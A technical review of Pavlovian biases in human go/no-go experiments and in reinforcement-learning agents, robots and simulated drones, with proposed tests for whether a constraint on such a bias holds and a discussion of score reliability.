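Algermissen and den Ouden, in *Goal-directed recruitment of Pavlovian biases through selective visual attention*, suggest that attention may offer a more flexible way to control what a reflex responds to. A person who already plans to act may look more at information about reward, and one who plans to hold still may look more at information about punishment, which would recruit a reflex that supports the plan. They studied this with eye tracking in two samples, of 35 and 64 people. They propose it partly because the bias remains strong in familiar environments, where it should fade if it were a default for unfamiliar or uncontrollable situations. In an agent,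 this approach would mean filtering the input to the Pavlovian controller instead of lowering ω.

### Training with new cues every day

Practice might reduce the bias even if people do not reliably suppress it when it matters most. In *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space*, Ereira, Pujol and colleagues (2021) trained five groups for three days each. Every version of the task used all four kinds of go/no-go trial, and the cues were new each day, so participants could not improve by remembering the right response to a particular picture.

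In three versions, participants pressed a key or did nothing. In the other two, they played a sheepdog and chose between the words "chase" and "ignore". Both words needed the same kind of key press, so any bias could only affect which word participants chose, not whether they moved. The most elaborate version showed animated sheep that ran into a barn, crossed the field or escaped, and was the only one without a one-second limit on responses.

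| Experiment | People | Response | Cues | Change in bias over three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | Press or not | Abstract, one cue repeated 10–15 times | None |
| 2 | 26 | "Chase" or "ignore", no time limit | Animated sheep, mixed order | Gone by the third day |
| 3 | 20 | Press or not | Abstract, mixed order | None |
| 4 | 18 | Press or not | Animated sheep, mixed order | None |
| 5 | 20 | "Chase" or "ignore", one-second limit | Abstract, mixed order | None |

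In the four experiments where the bias didn't change, the data were between about five and nine times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. In the second experiment, the bias was very strong on the first day, weaker on the second and undetectable on the third. The third day's data were about 3.5 times as likely without a bias as with one. An unusually strong bias on the first day could exaggerate the fall, but the bias also dropped significantly from the second day to the third (p = 0.03). Ereira and colleagues saw the same effect in a first group of 14 people and a second group of 12.

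After their last session, the 26 people also did the ordinary pressing task from the first experiment and showed no significant bias in it. This is very weak evidence that the bias was absent, because the data were only 1.2 times as likely without a bias as with one. The other groups that took this test did show a bias. People with a stronger bias in the word tasks tended to have a stronger one in the pressing task, though the correlation was only 0.28.

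It is unclear why the second version differed. Ereira and colleagues suggest that naming a sheep as something to chase helps people remember it, and that animals are easier to remember than patterns. The lack of a time limit is at least as plausible an explanation. The effect disappeared in the fifth experiment, which kept the words but removed the animated sheep and introduced a time limit. No version with both sheep and words had a time limit, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations. The groups were also small, and finding an effect in one group but not another is weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the groups directly.

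Participants in the second experiment lost their bias over the three days, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They got better at the conflict trials and worse at the others, much as one would expect if the bias had been helping on half the trials and hurting on the other half.

### A week on the hard trials

Fleming, Feng and colleagues ran a much larger test with 800 people, reported in *Training successfully reduces the strength of Pavlovian biases*. It was preregistered and double-blind. Everyone first did the full go/no-go task. Over the next five days, the training group practised only trials where the bias conflicts with the correct response, while the sham group practised only trials where the two agree. The follow-up analyses cover 690 people, half in each group.

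Accuracy in training rose from 69% to 86% in the conflict group and from 93% to 98% in the sham group. To measure the bias before and after, Fleming and colleagues fitted a model in which the lead of pressing over holding still is

q(go) − q(no-go) + g + π·v

Here q is a learned action value, g a general tendency to press, π the strength of the bias and v the learned value of the cue. Unlike the 2006 formula, this one keeps the learned action values at full weight however strong the bias is. The best-fitting version had separate biases for reward (approach) and threat (avoidance), and separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes.

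| Estimate | Before training | After conflict training | After sham training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance bias | About 1.5 | Near 0 | About 1.25 |
| General tendency to press (log odds) | About 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Bias in a simpler model with a single π | 0.54–0.55 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

In the simpler model, the change in bias differed between the two groups by a full standard deviation, a large effect for a psychological intervention. Most of that difference came from the conflict training, since the conflict group's estimated bias fell by 0.53 while the sham group's rose by only 0.09. The sham group's rise could have come from spending the week rehearsing the responses that the bias favours.

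Fleming and colleagues emphasize avoidance because the approach bias was already close to zero before training. That result depends on how the model divides the urge to press. If people have fully learned the cues, with v = 1 for reward and v = −1 for threat, a general tendency of 1.3 with no approach bias and an avoidance bias of 1.5 gives a push towards pressing of 1.3 for reward and −0.2 under threat. A general tendency of 0.55 with approach and avoidance biases of 0.75 each gives the same two numbers. The two descriptions make different predictions only in the early trials, before v has settled. When the researchers simulated data from known parameters, the model recovered both biases fairly well (correlations of 0.86 and 0.83), so those trials do carry information. The evidence that the total bias fell is still stronger than the evidence for how it divides into approach and avoidance,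 because the general tendency to press also fell.

The training had no detectable effect on the other measures. Depression scores fell slightly in both groups, from 9.1 to 8.7 on average, with no difference between them. Anxiety did not change. Neither a gambling task nor a test of how people judge ambiguous pictures showed an effect of the type of training. Fleming and colleagues attribute the lack of effects to their simple design, which used one cue for each kind of trial and kept the correct responses the same all week.

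Their other results suggest that these tests had little chance of showing transfer. Before training, the strength of a person's bias was unrelated to depression or anxiety, and to the gambling task's two parameters that earlier researchers had interpreted as approach and avoidance (correlations of 0.02 and 0.04). If the gambling task doesn't measure the Pavlovian bias, training could change the bias without changing the results on that task.

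### Whether the bias changed or only the answers

A more informative transfer test would use the same go/no-go task with new cues. The follow-up session repeated the tasks from the first day, and the description of the design implies that it reused the trained cues. If so, participants in the conflict group could have done better because they remembered what to do.

Memory of that kind could look like a weaker bias in the fitted model. Fleming and colleagues fitted the follow-up session separately from the first, with action values starting at 0, so the model leaves out anything participants remembered. Suppose a participant still has an avoidance pull of 1.5 but remembers that one threatening cue requires a press, and this memory favours pressing by 1.5. The two cancel, and a fit without memory could account for the early presses with a lower π. Memory would have the opposite effect in the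 sham group, who had practised the responses that agree with the bias, and their estimate in the simpler model did go up. But the rise was small, and their avoidance bias in the fuller model went down.

The estimates that might reveal a change in learned values are the least reliable. After conflict training, the estimates showed lower sensitivity to rewards, higher sensitivity to punishments, and altered learning rates for both. In the simulation test, the correlation between true and recovered values was −0.08 for the reward learning rate, −0.03 for reward sensitivity and 0.37 for punishment sensitivity, so Fleming and colleagues leave these parameters out of their conclusions. The simpler model gave the same result for the bias, which is reassuring about the statistics, but it makes the same assumption about starting values. The models therefore show that people's choices followed the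 bias much less after training, but not whether the pull itself had weakened.

The untrained cues could help distinguish a weaker avoidance bias from memorized answers. Someone with a weaker bias should be slower to settle on holding still for the threatening cue they had not practised, while someone who had only memorized the answers should hold still as readily as before. One parameter also has to account for both threatening cues, so memorizing the answer for one might lower the estimated bias only partly, unless changes in the other parameters compensated.

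A third possibility is that practice taught people that their actions matter, and so lowered ω through the kind of arbitration Dorfman and Gershman proposed. Fleming and colleagues explored this in simulations that carried ω over from one session to the next. The sham group would have learned less about the effect of their actions, because someone who chooses correctly on 98% of trials rarely sees what the other action does.

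In its summary of the trial, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit concludes that such exercises can strengthen top-down control over habitual responses. That is only one of these interpretations, since a memorized answer would need no extra control.

The two training studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Ereira and colleagues replaced the cues every day, which made memory for individual cues useless, and half of their training trials rewarded the reflex. Fleming and colleagues kept the same cues and used only training trials in which the reflex conflicted with the rewarded action. They also had far more participants, so they could have picked up a change too small to show in groups of about 20. The only evidence so far that a reduction carries over to new cues comes from 26 people playing a single game.

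Artificial agents can show the same difference between a memorized answer and a weaker bias. The 2006 agent learns values, and practice does not remove its fixed bias. Policy-gradient methods adjust the score of each action directly to increase reward, so they can learn to compensate for a bias. Suppose a built-in term adds 4 to the score of pecking, and training raises the score of holding back to 7. The agent then holds back on 95% of trials and appears to have lost the bias. But when it sees a new light that predicts food just as strongly, for which it has no learned preference, it pecks on 98% of trials.

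To train the bias itself, a designer could make the shared weight ω adjustable and keep changing the cues, so that lowering ω is the only improvement that lasts. Whether this helps depends on how often the bias is wrong. In a model like that of Fleming and colleagues, suppose the learned values favour the correct action by 1 and the bias raises or lowers that margin by 1. The agent is right on 88% of the trials where the bias agrees with the learned values and 50% of those where it conflicts. Without the bias, it is right on 73% of both kinds of trial, so removing the bias helps only if conflicts make up more than about 39% of the trials.

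## Drones, robots and simulated agents built with Pavlovian modules

Some engineers deliberately give machines the kind of Pavlovian bias that researchers try to reduce in experiments with people. A built-in response can protect a robot, or point it in a useful direction, before it has learned much. The designs differ in what could stop that response when it is wrong.

### A prediction wired to an action

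According to *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (2017), engineers mostly used a robot's pain signals to trigger preprogrammed movements. Such a reflex starts only once the harm has begun. In *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (2022), Butcher, Johanson and colleagues describe a response that can start before the event, which they call Pavlovian control, citing a 2014 paper by Modayil and Sutton. A program learns to predict an event and takes one fixed action whenever the prediction is above a threshold τ, and another otherwise. The best τ depends on how far ahead the program predicts, how long the action takes to work and how accurate the predictions are.

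Pavlovian control has no second controller to veto the action. On the omission schedule, a program that used it would behave like the earlier agent that always took the higher-scoring action. Its food supply would stay near τ, so with τ = 0.25 it would lose about 75% of its food.

A similar problem can arise when the reflex is right. If withdrawing always prevents an injury and the program predicts the robot's injuries, every successful withdrawal lowers the prediction until the robot stops withdrawing and gets hurt again. Its injury rate therefore also stays near τ. The designer can avoid this by having the program predict the danger instead, which is present whether or not the robot escapes it.

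Butcher and colleagues predicted the danger itself, in a simulated task called Frost Hollow. An agent moves along a line of seven squares and collects heat in the middle one. Twelve steps of heating earn one point, but a cold wind removes all the collected heat unless the agent is on one of the two end squares, three steps away. In the regular version, the wind blows for two steps in every ten, so the agent has to shelter from at least one gust per point.

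In what Butcher and colleagues call Pavlovian signalling, one program learned to predict the wind and sent a single bit, 1 for "soon" and 0 for "not soon", to a second program, which learned by reinforcement how to respond. Because the prediction was not tied to a fixed action, the second program could ignore the signal or use it differently. Without the signal, the second program never earned a point. With most of the predictors, it scored nearly as well as it did with an oracle that had the true time of the next gust. The predictor learned in less than one episode of 1,000 steps, while the second program needed roughly 600 episodes.

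One of the predictors could not track time, and it predicted that wind was near just after a gust and far off just before the next one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent still scored about as well with it as with the other predictors, presumably because the second program could learn what each value of the bit meant. A fixed reflex attached to the same bit would have sent the agent to shelter after the wind and back into the open before the next gust. With a learning rate of 0.01, however, the agent using one version of this predictor scored about 30 of the 50 available points when the wind was regular and almost none when the intervals varied.

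Butcher and colleagues also gave the signal to a person in virtual reality, a member of their own team who played for about ten hours. In one trial with irregular wind, the signal was unreliable for several gusts and the wind hit the player several times. He then overruled the signal and went back to his own sense of timing, but he left the warm area too early and wasted time.

### Separate values for reward and pain

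MaxPain is an older design for safer learning. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) gave an agent separate predictions of reward and pain, which it combined when choosing an action. Ordinary Q-learning values an action by assuming the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. Elfwing and Seymour argue that these best-case predictions don't always lead to the safest behaviour, so MaxPain also learns worst-case predictions.

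A small example, made up for this report, shows the effect. An agent stands one step from a narrow bridge. On the bridge, a step forward gives a reward of 1 and a step off the side gives a pain of 1. A trained Q-learner crosses, since it never has to step off. With a discount factor of 0.9, a MaxPain agent assigns a reward value of 0.9 and a pain value of 0.9 to stepping onto the bridge, and 0.81 of each to waiting one more step. If the choice rule weights reward by w and pain by 1 − w, stepping onto the bridge scores higher only when w is above one half. Below that, the agent favors waiting. More training doesn't change this, because the pain value assumes the worst available step even if the agent never takes it.

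So with a fixed w, only a larger reward could overcome an excessive fear. Shan and colleagues report that a 2021 version by Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe made the weights adaptive and discounted the two kinds of signal separately. Adaptive weights could let an agent reduce a fear that proves unfounded, if they respond to the right evidence. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) continued this line of work with a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, and added a classifier that sorts the robot's experience into separate stores for learning about reward and pain.

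MaxPain associates pain with actions and has no built-in responses, so it is closer to a second instrumental controller than to a Pavlovian one. Mahajan and colleagues, whose agent does have built-in withdrawal actions, cite it as support for a separate punishment system.

### Fear learned from a parent's examples

An agent can learn from pain only if it survives and receives a signal. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) study hazards that, like death, end an episode without any penalty. They took their idea from young animals that learn fear from their parents, and they compare it to a parent's warning about a hot stove.

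They first recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the fatal area within three moves, and 38 in which it made three moves elsewhere. A neural network with an external memory learned to distinguish the two kinds. While the agent trains, this network compares the agent's latest three images with what it has stored and estimates the probability that the agent is heading for danger. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. The agent learns from the sum of this fear signal and the task reward, using PPO, a common policy-gradient method.

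In the task, called Sidewalk, the agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode with no other feedback. An episode lasts at most 150 steps, and the reward for reaching the goal shrinks the longer the agent takes. Sanchez and colleagues compared three thresholds with plain PPO and with an earlier form of fear based on single images instead of sequences. They averaged the results over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

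| Agent | Episode length (steps) | Fear signal per episode | Task reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

Almost no episode ended at the goal, so a longer episode means the agent stayed out of the street longer. The two lower thresholds lengthened episodes by 14 and 20 steps, and the highest shortened them by 7.

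Sanchez and colleagues interpret the threshold as resilience to fear. When it is low, anything that resembles the examples frightens the agent, which they compare to generalized anxiety disorder. A high threshold limits this fear to close copies of the examples, so the agent takes more risks and, they argue, finds the goal more often. The evidence for more frequent success is thin. The fearful agents' best average reward was 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method that started from known optimal policies. If each success earned about 0.769, the fearful agents reached the goal in perhaps one episode in a thousand, too rarely to rank the thresholds. Sanchez and colleagues also expected the lowest threshold to give the longest episodes, but the middle threshold did, though the ranges for the two overlap.

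The paper's main text describes a threshold that switches the fear signal on, but the algorithm in the appendix multiplies the danger probability by the threshold value. If the experiments used the appendix version, a setting of 0.95 produced the strongest fear signal, and the comparison with anxiety would have to be reversed.

Fear of single images did the most harm. It gave the agent a small negative reward all the time, averaging about −0.49 per step, even when the agent was doing nothing dangerous. Over three steps, the penalty exceeded the reward for reaching the goal. Sanchez and colleagues liken this to a cost of living, which made it worthwhile for the agent to end the episode. As a result, the agent died almost twice as fast as one with no fear, even though it was built to fear death.

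The fear network had finished learning before the agents began, and its output was part of what PPO maximized. Only the task reward could have outweighed the fear, and the agents hardly ever found any. The fear signal did not fade with experience, and it lacked the potential-based form that would have left the best policy unchanged. Sanchez and colleagues describe how animals suppress a fear that proves unfounded, but their agent cannot do this. Their equations include a factor for how much the agent trusts the examples, but they fixed it at 1 and left adjustable trust to later work.

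The researchers warn against using fear conditioning in critical infrastructure, because a wrongly set threshold could lead the agent to take unexpected risks. The agent with a threshold of 0.95 may already be a mild case of this, because it survived for less time than the agent without fear. They also warn that an unbalanced set of examples could teach an agent to treat a group of people as a danger.

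### Drones that approach doorways and avoid areas without GPS

Shan and colleagues' search agents have all three controllers: Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed. Four simulated agents, which could be drones, search a walled area of 24 by 36 metres for a radio beacon. The mission ends when their combined measurements could locate the beacon to within half a metre. Doorways are good cues because the signal improves in the beacon's room. Areas without GPS are bad cues because an agent's estimate of its own position there is typically off by about ten metres in each direction.

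Each agent receives a reward of 100 for finding the beacon and a penalty of 1.2 for a collision. It also receives a reward of 8 for entering a doorway from a place without a clear line to the beacon, and a penalty of 8 for entering an area without GPS. A stronger radio signal adds a small reward, while a draining battery and a long mission lower the reward. The Pavlovian controller learns the value V(s) of each position from all of these rewards and penalties combined. The choice rule adds the magnitude of this value, |V(s)|, to the score of a move into a doorway and subtracts it from the score of a move into an area without GPS. A constant scales this term, but Shan and colleagues fixed it at 1.

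The bias uses only the size of V, not its sign, so the type of cue alone determines whether the bias pulls or pushes the agent. Learning can shrink the bias to zero but cannot reverse it. For example, if the agent learns that the position in front of a doorway has a value of −5, the pull into the doorway is +5, and it grows as the value gets worse.

The bias can also be much larger than the 8 points attached to the cue, because V includes the expected reward for finding the beacon. Suppose the agent can take a short route through an area without GPS, worth 75 after all penalties, or a detour worth 50. If it has been taking the detour, V is about 50 where the routes divide. The short route then scores 75 − 50 = 25, which is less than the detour's 50, even though the agent has correctly learned that the short route is better. The short route scores higher only if it is worth more than twice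 as much as the detour. These figures are not in the paper, but the rule follows from its equations.

The arbiter in Shan and colleagues' program weighs only habit against planning. It counts how often each controller's prediction errors were negligible and gives more weight to the controller whose errors were negligible more often. By their formula, a planner with 80 negligible errors out of 100 has a reliability of 404, and a habitual controller with 50 out of 100 has a reliability of 101, so the planner gets about 80% of the weight. The program then adds the Pavlovian term at full strength regardless of these weights, so no amount of evidence that the bias is wrong would lower the term's weight.

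The planner is not an independent check either, because after each real move it replays two remembered ones, and the remembered rewards include the 8 points for cues. A low battery also sharpens the softmax, by a factor of up to 1.8 when combined with a long mission. An agent with a wrong bias would therefore follow it most consistently when it had the least energy left.

Agents with the Pavlovian term came to rely less on the planner than agents without it. Shan and colleagues explain that the bias keeps agents away from uncertain areas, so their habitual values become more accurate. This is plausible, but reliance on the planner would also fall if the agents were wrong to stay away. An agent makes no prediction errors in a place it never visits, so a mistaken bias could make the habitual controller look reliable.

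They compared four versions: habit alone, habit with the Pavlovian term, habit with planning, and all three together. Each could train for up to 1,200 episodes of at most 800 steps, and the learning curves average 40 simulations. The full version settled fastest, after about 200 episodes. In the example shown for habit with the Pavlovian term, the agents still took roundabout routes after 100 episodes but completed the mission in 31 steps by the last episode. Agents without the Pavlovian term also learned to use the doorways, but later and less consistently.

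The evidence for greater safety is a set of plotted paths, not counts of collisions or of entries into areas without GPS. With only habit and planning, the final paths touched the edge of one such area, while the full version's paths stayed well away from it.

All these results come from one map, with the same starting points and beacon position. Shan and colleagues assume that the agents already know what each cue predicts, and the cues predict it correctly. The simulations therefore show that correct hints speed up learning. None of them includes a doorway that leads the agents away from the beacon, or an area without GPS that they ought to cross.

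The doorway reward also appears to allow the kind of loop that trapped the simulated cyclist. Under the printed equations, an agent could step in and out of a doorway and collect 8 points every second move. At the paper's discount factor of 0.98, these points add up to 8/(1 − 0.98²), or about 202, twice the reward for finding the beacon. The penalties for battery use and time would reduce this total by at most 24. The trained agents did finish their missions, so the program may have restricted the reward in a way the equations don't show.

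An earlier paper by the same team, *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to check the cues. In an initial stage, agents record how much reward follows each candidate cue. A cue that improves performance gets a positive value in proportion to the average benefit, and one that worsens it gets a negative value. This would identify a doorway that leads nowhere, provided it already led nowhere during the initial stage. In the paper's simulation, however, every doorway was worth +5 and every area without GPS −5 (the later paper used 8 instead of 5). The simulation used the same kind of building and the same four combinations of controllers, and the full combination again learned fastest, averaged over 60 runs of 2,400 episodes.

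Guidi and colleagues also mention a related method that gives the extra reward in potential-based form once an agent has met a validated cue. This would remove the incentive to circle through a doorway, but it would not remove the bias that Shan and colleagues add when the agent chooses an action.

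## Testing whether a constraint holds

The simulated search drones did well in buildings where doorways and areas without GPS always meant what the designers had assumed. To test whether a constraint on the bias holds, a designer also has to put the agent in places where the built-in response is wrong. The procedure below was assembled for this report from published tasks, and no study has validated it as a whole.

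| Test | What to measure | What failure looks like | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of rewards collected once behaviour settles | The agent keeps making the response that cancels the reward | No controller can veto the reflex |
| Detour with a misleading cue | Share of starting points from which the agent reaches the goal first, with the cue on and off | The agent finds the goal with the cue off, but with it on heads for the cue or gets stuck | The cue's pull outweighs the goal |
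| Go/no-go with all four trial types | Accuracy on each type separately | Lower accuracy on the conflict trials | A bias in choice, in learning, or in both |
| Switch from uncontrollable to controllable outcomes | Trials needed to match a fresh copy of the agent | The bias lingers after actions begin to matter | The arbiter clings to old evidence, or the agent never tries the alternative |
| New cues after training | First choices on cues the agent has never acted on | The bias returns | The agent memorised answers and kept its bias |

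Every test needs to compare the agent with a copy whose Pavlovian weight ω is 0. If that copy fails too, the agent has a problem other than the bias.

### Running the tests

In the omission test, the settled behaviour also gives a rough estimate of ω. If the agent follows the model of Dayan and colleagues and holds back on a share p of trials, their equilibrium equation can be solved for the weight:

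ω = [1 − ln(p/(1 − p))/β] / (1 + p)

At a choice sharpness β of 5, an agent that settles at 85% has a weight of about 0.35. The designer should repeat the test with threats, where the agent has to act to prevent harm, because the same weight can do much more damage there. The test is also worth repeating after long training, since the Brelands' pigs worked well for weeks before they began to drop their coins.

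For the detour test, the designer can use the 2006 maze and place the light so that approaching it leads away from the food. Some starting points should be close to the light, and some should have a fence between the agent and the light. A second version needs a false warning, such as a harmless area that the agent has to cross but that is marked as dangerous.

The go/no-go test covers both rewards and threats. *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which people received careful instructions and plenty of practice. They chose correctly on more than 95% of trials of every type, yet the threat of a loss still slowed their presses. High accuracy can therefore hide a bias that would reappear under pressure. To check for this in a program, the designer can record the score of each action as well as the choice, and see by how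 much the right action outscored the others.

The switch test adapts Dorfman and Gershman's second experiment, but the uncontrollable phase always comes first. To keep surprise from affecting the result, some cues in that phase can lead to reward on 80% of trials and others on 20%, whatever the agent does. In the second phase, the right action leads to reward on 80% of trials and the wrong one on 20%. An agent that has learned these rates makes the same average prediction error in both phases, so only its control over reward changes.

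Dorfman and Gershman's rule would do poorly here. Suppose an agent spends 100 trials with a cue that is followed by reward at random half the time, and tries both actions equally often. Its weight ω rises to about 0.87. If one action is then rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%, ω takes about 50 more trials to fall to one half, compared with fewer than ten in a fresh copy of the agent. A captured agent could take far longer because it hardly ever tries the other action. To tell slow arbitration from capture, the designer can force the other action on some trials and check whether ω then falls at the normal rate.

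Most training studies lack the last test. Ereira and colleagues came close to it, but the test can be cleaner when the agent is a program. The designer first shows the agent what a new cue predicts, on trials where the agent cannot act, and then records its first free choice. By then the agent has learned a value for the cue but none for the actions, so any preference for the built-in response comes from the bias.

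### What one person's score is worth

These tasks reliably show a bias in groups of people, but an individual's score can change a great deal from one session to the next. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) collects test-retest correlations from earlier studies. In one study, the bias estimated by a fitted model correlated at only 0.10 between sessions 6 to 18 months apart. In another, over two weeks, the correlation was 0.40 for a score based on accuracy and 0.25 for the bias estimated by a model.

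The 0.10 correlation comes from *Change, stability, and instability in the Pavlovian guidance of behaviour* (Moutoussis, Bullmore and colleagues, 2018) and is based on 556 young people retested after 18 months on average. A smaller group of 61, retested after six months, showed no significant correlation. IQ scores in the large group correlated at 0.77 between sessions, so the participants had not changed in every respect. The fitting method was not the main problem either, since it recovered known parameters from simulated players much better than it reproduced people's earlier scores.

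Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues (2023) obtained the two-week figures from 114 adults. Their title, *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent*, makes a stronger claim than their discussion, where they call the evidence moderate and note that psychologists usually want a reliability of at least 0.7. The 95% confidence interval for the modelled bias ran from 0.07 to 0.41. *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks* reports more discouraging results. None of its go/no-go model parameters had an intraclass correlation (the share of variation that comes from stable differences between people) distinguishable from zero, although some ordinary correlations were significant.

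If two randomly chosen people are each tested twice and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.10 between sessions gives the person with the stronger bias in the first session a 53% chance of having the stronger bias again. The chance is 58% at 0.25, 63% at 0.40 and 75% at 0.7. A score with a reliability of 0.10 is almost useless for identifying the more biased of two people, even if the average bias of a group is beyond doubt.

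Unreliable scores also make links with other traits harder to detect. If the bias truly correlated at 0.5 with some perfectly measured trait, a bias score with a reliability of 0.25 would on average show a correlation of only 0.25 (0.5 × √0.25). This weakens the earlier null results, in which the bias showed no correlation with depression, anxiety or impatience.

Zorowitz and colleagues suspected that the task was part of the problem. In their first experiment, 103 people decided which robots on a conveyor belt needed repair. Each block contained one robot of each trial type, and a coloured light showed whether participants could win or lose points. Participants who found that one of the two robots offering points needed a press could deduce that the other did not. After the first session, most participants scored close to the maximum, and the measured biases fell by half or more.

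The second experiment had 110 new participants. It used many more robots, each for only a short time, and no longer guaranteed one of each type. These changes removed the shortcut and kept people learning, which is when the bias is strongest.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Robots per session | 8 | 24 |
| Trials per robot | 30 | 8, 10 or 12 |
| Approach bias: correlation between sessions | 0.40 | 0.71 |
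| Avoidance bias: correlation between sessions | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Approach bias: intraclass correlation | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Avoidance bias: intraclass correlation | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The correlations rose considerably, but the intraclass correlation for avoidance did not change. The researchers also changed the colours, the symbols and the time limit, so the extra robots may not be the only cause of the gain. They estimated both sessions in a single statistical model, so data from each session influenced the estimate for the other. A laboratory that fits one session by itself should expect reliability below 0.7.

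Practice still reduced the bias slightly in the new version. Tests of a training method on people therefore need an untrained comparison group, because repeating the test can lower the score without any training.

Restoring the same saved copy of a program before every test avoids practice effects, but chance still affects the result. With 30 trials of each type and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the usual bias score is about 8 percentage points if the trials are independent. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 525 trials of each type.

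### A bias in choice or a bias in learning

Even a precise go/no-go score doesn't show what caused it. Swart, Froböse and colleagues (2017), in *Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action*, show that part of the score can come from the learning bias mentioned earlier, in which people learn faster when rewarded for pressing than when rewarded for staying still. That bias is a fault in the instrumental controller rather than a Pavlovian influence on choice.

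A small simulation, which follows average values instead of drawing random outcomes, shows how the two can be told apart. A cue pays 1 on half of all trials, whatever the agent does, so there is no reason to prefer pressing. Both agents have β = 5 and start with a value of 0.5 for each action. The first agent learns normally, at a rate of 0.2, but adds 0.1 to the score of pressing whenever a cue predicts reward. The second agent adds nothing, but it learns from rewarded presses at a rate of 0.3 and from everything else at 0.2. Its value for pressing settles where gains and losses balance:

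0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × 0.2 × q, which gives q = 0.6

Its value for holding still stays at 0.5, so pressing ends up with the same lead of 0.1 in both agents.

| Chance of pressing | Response bias | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 62% | 50% |
| After five presses | 62% | 59% |
| After long practice | 62% | 62% |
| First trial with a new cue that predicts the same reward | 62% | 50% |
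| After practice, with the bonus for pressing set to zero | 50% | 62% |
| After practice, five presses after making the learning rates equal | 62% | 54% |

A designer who looked only at practised behaviour could not tell these agents apart, and might apply the wrong fix. Lowering ω fixes the first agent but does not help the second, which needs equal learning rates and enough new experience to correct its stored values. A planner with an accurate model would also avoid the second fault, because it doesn't rely on those values.

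Swart and colleagues separated the two biases by giving participants two buttons, as they did again in their later study of theta rhythms. Pressing the wrong button was still rewarded on 20% of trials, so faster learning from reward could also favour that button, and they used fitted models as well. A coloured edge showed whether each cue offered a win or threatened a loss. Participants pressed more for wins from the first trial, before they could have learned anything about the actions.

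The model with both a response bias and a learning bias best fitted the choices of these roughly 100 people. The typical strength of the response bias was 0.47 in a model without the learning bias, but 0.12 in the model with both. Much of what earlier one-button studies attributed to a Pavlovian response bias may therefore have come from learning. The typical learning rate was about four times as high when people were rewarded for pressing (0.034) as when they were punished for not pressing (0.008).

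Stopping learning before the test also separates effects on choice from effects on learning. *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias* describes an experiment in which people took methylphenidate only after they had finished learning, so the drug's effect on their choices could not have come from changes in learning. With an artificial agent, the designer can freeze the learned values and change only the cue.

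### Rare failures

An agent can score well on average and still fail completely in one situation. An agent that is right 95% of the time on each of 20 cues has the same average as one that is always right on 19 cues and always wrong on the last. If the last cue marks a hazard that destroys the agent, the second agent is much worse. The designer should report accuracy on the worst cue and from the worst starting point alongside the average.

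A long run without failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. An agent that fails on 1% of trials has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure, so 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

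The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a designer trains ten agents and tests each 30 times. If the fault arises in training, so that an agent either always fails or never does, the 300 trials provide only ten independent results. If none of the ten agents fails, the upper bound on the share of faulty agents is 26%.

The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If the reflex opposes the right action in only 3 of the 300 trials, success on all three leaves an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate for such trials. A designer who wants to lower that bound to 1% needs 300 trials of this kind.

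An agent can perform much worse under conditions that the test didn't include. For example, suppose an agent follows the 2006 choice rule with ω = 0.2 and β = 5, and the right action is worth 1 more than following the cue. The agent chooses correctly 95% of the time when the cue predicts a reward of 1, but only about 0.25% of the time when a cue predicts a reward of 10, even though ω is the same and its action values are still correct.

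The designer can strengthen the cue until the agent gives in, rather than repeating one setting. This agent is equally likely to resist the cue or give in when the cue predicts a reward of 4, and knowing that limit is more useful than another 300 successes with weak cues. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest a similar test for people, in which the reward for holding still would increase until a participant had no preference between holding still and pressing.
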